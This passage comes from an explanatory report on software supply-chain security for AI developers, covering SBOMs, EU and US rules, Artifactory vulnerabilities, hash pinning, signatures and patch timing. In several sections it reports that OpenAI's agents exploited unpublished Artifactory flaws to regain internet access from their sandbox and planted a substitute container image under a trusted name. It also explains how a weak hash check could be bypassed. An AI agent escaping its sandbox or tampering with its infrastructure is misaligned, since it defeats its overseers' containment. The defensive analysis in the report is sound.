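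None of this is compulsory, and the Working Group says an SBOM for AI isn't enough by itself to make the supply chain more secure. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work until July 2025, liked many of the groups but said many were "hard to measure or even hard to define", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. Two companies could describe a dataset's origin or a model's robustness very differently, whereas a content hash is either right or wrong. CISA's own update in July added no fields for AI.

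### What the rules require

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), a manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that a vulnerability is being exploited, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Organisations that support open-source projects have similar duties to the extent that they take part in developing a product.

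The duty to produce an SBOM comes later, when the rest of the Act takes effect on 11 December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery. Manufacturers will have to include one in their technical documentation. According to slides by Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2024), dated shortly before the Act's adoption, they won't have to publish it but must give it to the authorities on request. The Act requires the SBOM to cover at least the top-level dependencies, so the first inventory in the example above could meet that minimum even though it omits FFmpeg.

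The US federal government has moved in the other direction. On 23 January 2026, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew two memoranda that had required agencies to collect a standard form in which suppliers vouched for their development practices. The government had already dropped a plan to write the form into procurement rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They may require an SBOM by contract, and if they do so for a cloud service, the memo tells them to ask for one that covers the system as it actually runs.

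Neither set of rules is aimed at the internal systems where AI developers keep weights or test agents. The rules probably affect those systems mainly through suppliers such as JFrog, which sells software that customers install on their own machines.

### Two sets of flaws in Artifactory

The Artifactory flaws that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 had no public record at the time. An inventory would have shown that OpenAI ran Artifactory, but a scanner would have found no match for those flaws.

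JFrog's *Potential authentication bypass leading to administrative access in Artifactory* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-82329, dates from 28 August and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8. Under the default settings, anyone who could reach an Artifactory server over the network could become its administrator without logging in. JFrog released fixes the same day. By 1 September, the security company watchTowr had seen attackers use the flaw to create administrator tokens, according to SOC Prime's *CVE-2026-82329*. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September and gave US federal agencies until 5 September to act.

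| | Flaw that restored the agents' internet access | CVE-2026-82329 |
|---|---|---|
| First known use | 8 July 2026 | By 1 September 2026 |
| Public advisory | 27 July | 28 August |
| Order of events | Used 19 days before the advisory | Advisory at most four days before first known use |
| What an inventory could show before first use | That Artifactory was present | Which servers needed the fix |

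An operator with an up-to-date inventory could have found every affected server within minutes on 28 August. Without one, staff would have had to ask around and might have missed a server that a team had set up for a short project and forgotten.

The inventory needs exact version numbers. JFrog fixed the flaw separately in six series of Artifactory, from version 7.111.21 in the oldest to 7.161.20 in the newest. Operators who had installed 7.161.15 to fix the July flaws were still vulnerable, as were those running 7.161.19, which came out three days before the advisory. An inventory that lists only "Artifactory 7.161" doesn't show which servers have the fix. A scanner might or might not flag versions older than 7.111.4, depending on its source, because JFrog's CVE record includes every version before 7.111.21 but its advisory starts at 7.111.4.

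This case supports inventories more than it supports SBOMs. Companies install Artifactory deliberately, so a plain list of installed software and versions is enough to find it. RAND's plan requires such a list from SL3 upwards, and the US memo still requires one but makes SBOMs optional. An SBOM is necessary when the faulty component is inside another product, as FFmpeg is in OpenCV.

On 11 September, CISA added two more Artifactory flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. One was the flaw that could give strangers an anonymous user's token even when Anonymous Access was off.

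### Useful tool or paperwork

The vulnerable decoder inside vLLM provides the best argument for SBOMs in AI systems. An operator whose inventory included the compiled code inside packages could have known about it almost five months before vLLM's advisory, and turned off video or isolated the decoder. CISA also says organisations with SBOMs respond to new vulnerabilities much faster than those without. This is plausible, but CISA gives no measurements.

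Stronger data supports the argument that SBOMs are mostly paperwork. Wang and colleagues found that every tool filled in all the fields the SBOM formats require but left large gaps in the information governments ask for. They call this an "illusion of completeness". A supplier can hand over a valid document that omits most of the software, and a customer who files it without checking gains nothing. In his memo, Vought called the earlier federal process "unproven and burdensome", but he cited no evidence of what it cost or achieved.

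The two arguments are about different uses of an SBOM. It is weak as proof that a supplier's product is safe, because the recipient can't easily see what it leaves out. It is much more useful as an internal search index that a developer generates from its own running images and then tests. One simple test is to check that the index lists a component the developer knows is on its server, such as FFmpeg. Even a perfect index wouldn't have prevented the incidents at Irregular, which involved no software flaw, or warned of the zero-days in July.

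### What hashes, signatures and attestations prove

An inventory records what should be on a machine. Developers also need to check that a file is the one they meant to install.

The simplest check, called pinning, uses a content hash. The developer records the hash of a chosen file, and the installer later refuses any file with a different hash. Package managers can store hashes in a lockfile, and container software can request an image by its hash instead of by name and version.

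A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a secret key or controls an account. It lets a user accept new versions from the same publisher, which a pinned hash can't do. A provenance attestation is also signed, and it describes how the file was built as well as who published it.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The file is identical to the one that someone recorded | That file was already malicious or faulty |
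| Signature | The holder of a certain key or account signed it | An attacker stole the key, or the publisher signed a faulty file |
| Provenance attestation | A certain process built it from a certain source | An attacker controlled the process |

None of these checks shows that a file is harmless. TanStack's malicious packages carried valid attestations, and every vulnerable version of Artifactory was genuine JFrog software.

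The checks still stop some attacks. When LiteLLM was first attacked, in March 2026, the attackers seem to have bypassed the normal release process, so installers could have rejected the malicious versions if LiteLLM's genuine releases had carried attestations and users had required them. In the second attack, in October, the attacker used stolen tokens to start and approve a release, so an attestation from the release process would probably have been valid. Pinned hashes would have protected existing installations from both attacks, because the malicious versions were new files.

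Model files need the same protection. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes each file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature. The check fails if even a single weight has changed, or if a settings file has been added or altered. Signing therefore also covers the settings and Python code that safetensors leaves unprotected.

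Hashing a model to check its signature is quick. At an assumed reading speed of 2 gigabytes a second, a model with 405 billion parameters, which takes up 810 gigabytes, can be hashed in just under seven minutes. But users also have to check who signed it. The person behind the fake privacy filter on Hugging Face could have added a valid signature with their own key, which would have helped only users who noticed that the signer wasn't OpenAI. A malicious publisher can also sign a model that exploits the flaws in NeMo or Transformers.

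### The substituted container image

A hash check would probably have stopped the image that OpenAI's agents stored in Artifactory's cache under a trusted image's name. A system that requests an image by name accepts whatever the cache returns, but if it requests the image by hash, it recalculates the hash after the download and doesn't start the container unless the two hashes match.

Whether a hash check works depends on where the expected hash comes from. If the system had asked Artifactory for the current hash of the trusted image, the agents might have been able to supply the hash of their substitute. The expected hash has to be stored somewhere the agents can't change, such as a configuration file outside the sandbox. A signature would also have worked if the system had required one from the image's real publisher and the agents didn't have that publisher's key.

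OpenAI hasn't said whether its systems requested images by name or by hash. Pinning by hash would not have stopped the agents from reaching the internet, because the copy of Artifactory they misused was genuine and its hash would have matched.

### Patching when AI finds the flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

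If that was right, such models first affect flaws that are already public. Defenders gain when a model finds a flaw before attackers do, but a model that can turn a published fix into a working attack helps attackers, because it shortens the time everyone else has to install the fix. Later cases suggest that finding flaws has also become easier. OpenAI's agents found several zero-days in Artifactory in July, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found more in virtual machine software.

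JFrog concludes from the July incident that speed of repair is now the most important factor in security. It notes that it can update its cloud service for all customers at once, whereas customers who run Artifactory themselves have to act on their own. JFrog sells the cloud service and so benefits from this comparison, but CVE-2026-82329 supports the point. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers by the time of the advisory, and the later attacks were on servers that customers ran themselves.

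The usual patching deadlines look slow compared with how quickly attackers move. RAND's SL3 allows seven days for critical updates, but attackers were using CVE-2026-82329 within four days, so a developer could have met the deadline and still lost control of its package proxy.

More discoveries also mean more updates. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a component has 10 critical fixes a year and its operator takes seven days to install each one. If those periods don't overlap, the component spends 70 days a year with a publicly known critical flaw. If AI raises the number of fixes to 40, the operator must install each within 42 hours to keep the total at 70 days. Artifactory's 7.161 series had at least four security releases between late July and 28 August, so such a pace is plausible.

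In the long run, finding and fixing many flaws should leave fewer for attackers. But an operator benefits only when everyone in the supply chain passes the fix on, and finding flaws faster doesn't shorten delays like Ubuntu's with the kernel flaw.

### Updating at once or waiting

A developer who waits a few days before installing a new release gives others time to notice if it is malicious. In the package attacks of 2026, the malicious versions were detected or removed within about three hours, so a delay of even one day would have avoided them. The counterfeit PyTorch dependency of 2022, however, was available for about five days.

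Those times overstate the benefit of waiting, because the known attacks were unusually easy to notice. A week's delay might not help against a package aimed at a single company. Waiting also relies on somebody else installing the release first. Security companies' scanners do this automatically, but crashes on users' machines exposed the LiteLLM malware in March.

Waiting to install updates is risky when they contain urgent fixes. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 updates a year. One is malicious and is removed within a day, and 20 fix flaws that attackers begin to exploit four days after the fix is released. Installing every update immediately means running the malicious release. Waiting seven days avoids that release but leaves each of the 20 flaws open to active attack for three days. Waiting three days avoids both problems. These numbers are also invented, and if AI lets attackers exploit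 a flaw within a day of its fix, no waiting period reliably avoids both problems.

A better rule is to let routine releases wait several days but install a fix for a serious flaw in an exposed component as soon as someone confirms that it matches the maker's advisory. Pinned hashes make this practical because no dependency changes until a person or a checked process approves the new hash. If neither does, a vulnerable version can stay in place indefinitely.

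Attackers can exploit the exception by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix. Publishers can also weaken their own controls in haste, as LiteLLM did when it relaxed its approval rule shortly before the October attack.

An operator can sometimes reduce the risk from a flaw by blocking access to the faulty service until the update is ready. For most companies, keeping Artifactory off the public internet would have made CVE-2026-82329 much less urgent. Blocking access doesn't work for a package proxy in an agent sandbox, because the agents need to reach it. The flaw required only network access and the default settings, so until the developer installed the fix, any agent that could request a package might also have been able to become the proxy's administrator. The safe choice in that case is to stop the agents before updating the proxy.
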